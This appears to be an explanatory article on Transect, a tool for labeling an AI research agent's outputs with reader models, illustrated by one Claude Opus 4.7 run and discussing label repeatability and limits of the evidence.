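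A Spec limits the analyst's freedom most if the analyst finishes it before seeing the runs. Otherwise, the analyst could rewrite the categories until the results look interesting and then apply the final version consistently. Transect lets people compare the revisions the analyst kept, but an outsider may not learn about the discarded ones. Transect also can't guarantee that rerunning the reader models will produce the same labels.

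#### One run of almost 13 million tokens

The demonstration uses a single run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 was asked to find a way to detect harmful changes in a model's data and write a machine-learning paper about it. The agent launched 79 sub-agents, which generated 89% of the tokens. A human operator sent it 57 messages, mostly about permissions and tools.

Reviewing and writing the manuscript used about three quarters of the tokens. Of the main agent's 580 outputs, the reader model labeled only two as forming hypotheses, compared with 56 as reflecting. This suggests that the agent spent little effort on new ideas, but each output could have only one main label, so the count would miss a hypothesis that the agent proposed while interpreting a result. Pilditch and colleagues acknowledge this and call a missing label weak evidence that the behavior was absent.

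Claude Opus 4.7 judged every output five times to test whether the labels were repeatable. All five labels agreed for 81.7% of outputs when it classified research activities and for 82.1% when it used categories specific to the paper. If all outputs were equally difficult, a model that gave its usual label 96% of the time would produce about this much agreement (0.96^5 = 0.82). But the disagreements were concentrated in certain categories, including reflecting and interpreting evidence.

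Such disagreements could distort small counts the most. The research-activity labels were split on 106 of the 580 outputs, and only two outputs were labeled as forming hypotheses. If even a few of the 106 belonged in that category, its count would be several times higher. The conclusion that writing and review dominated is safer, because many labels would have to be wrong to change it.

Agreement was slightly lower when the model judged why agents opened files that other agents had written. All five labels agreed in 77.6% of the 214 cases it labeled, but another 558 of the 922 cases remained unclear.

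Nobody compared these labels with human judgments in the demonstration, so we don't know how many were correct. The same model acted as both agent and reader, and might have repeated its own misunderstanding in all five passes. Transect supports several different reader models, which could reveal some of these mistakes, but the demonstration used only one for the activity labels. It also covered only one run, so we can't tell whether the agent would divide its effort the same way in another. Pilditch and colleagues say that firm conclusions would require repeated runs on several tasks, as well as labels that experts assigned independently.
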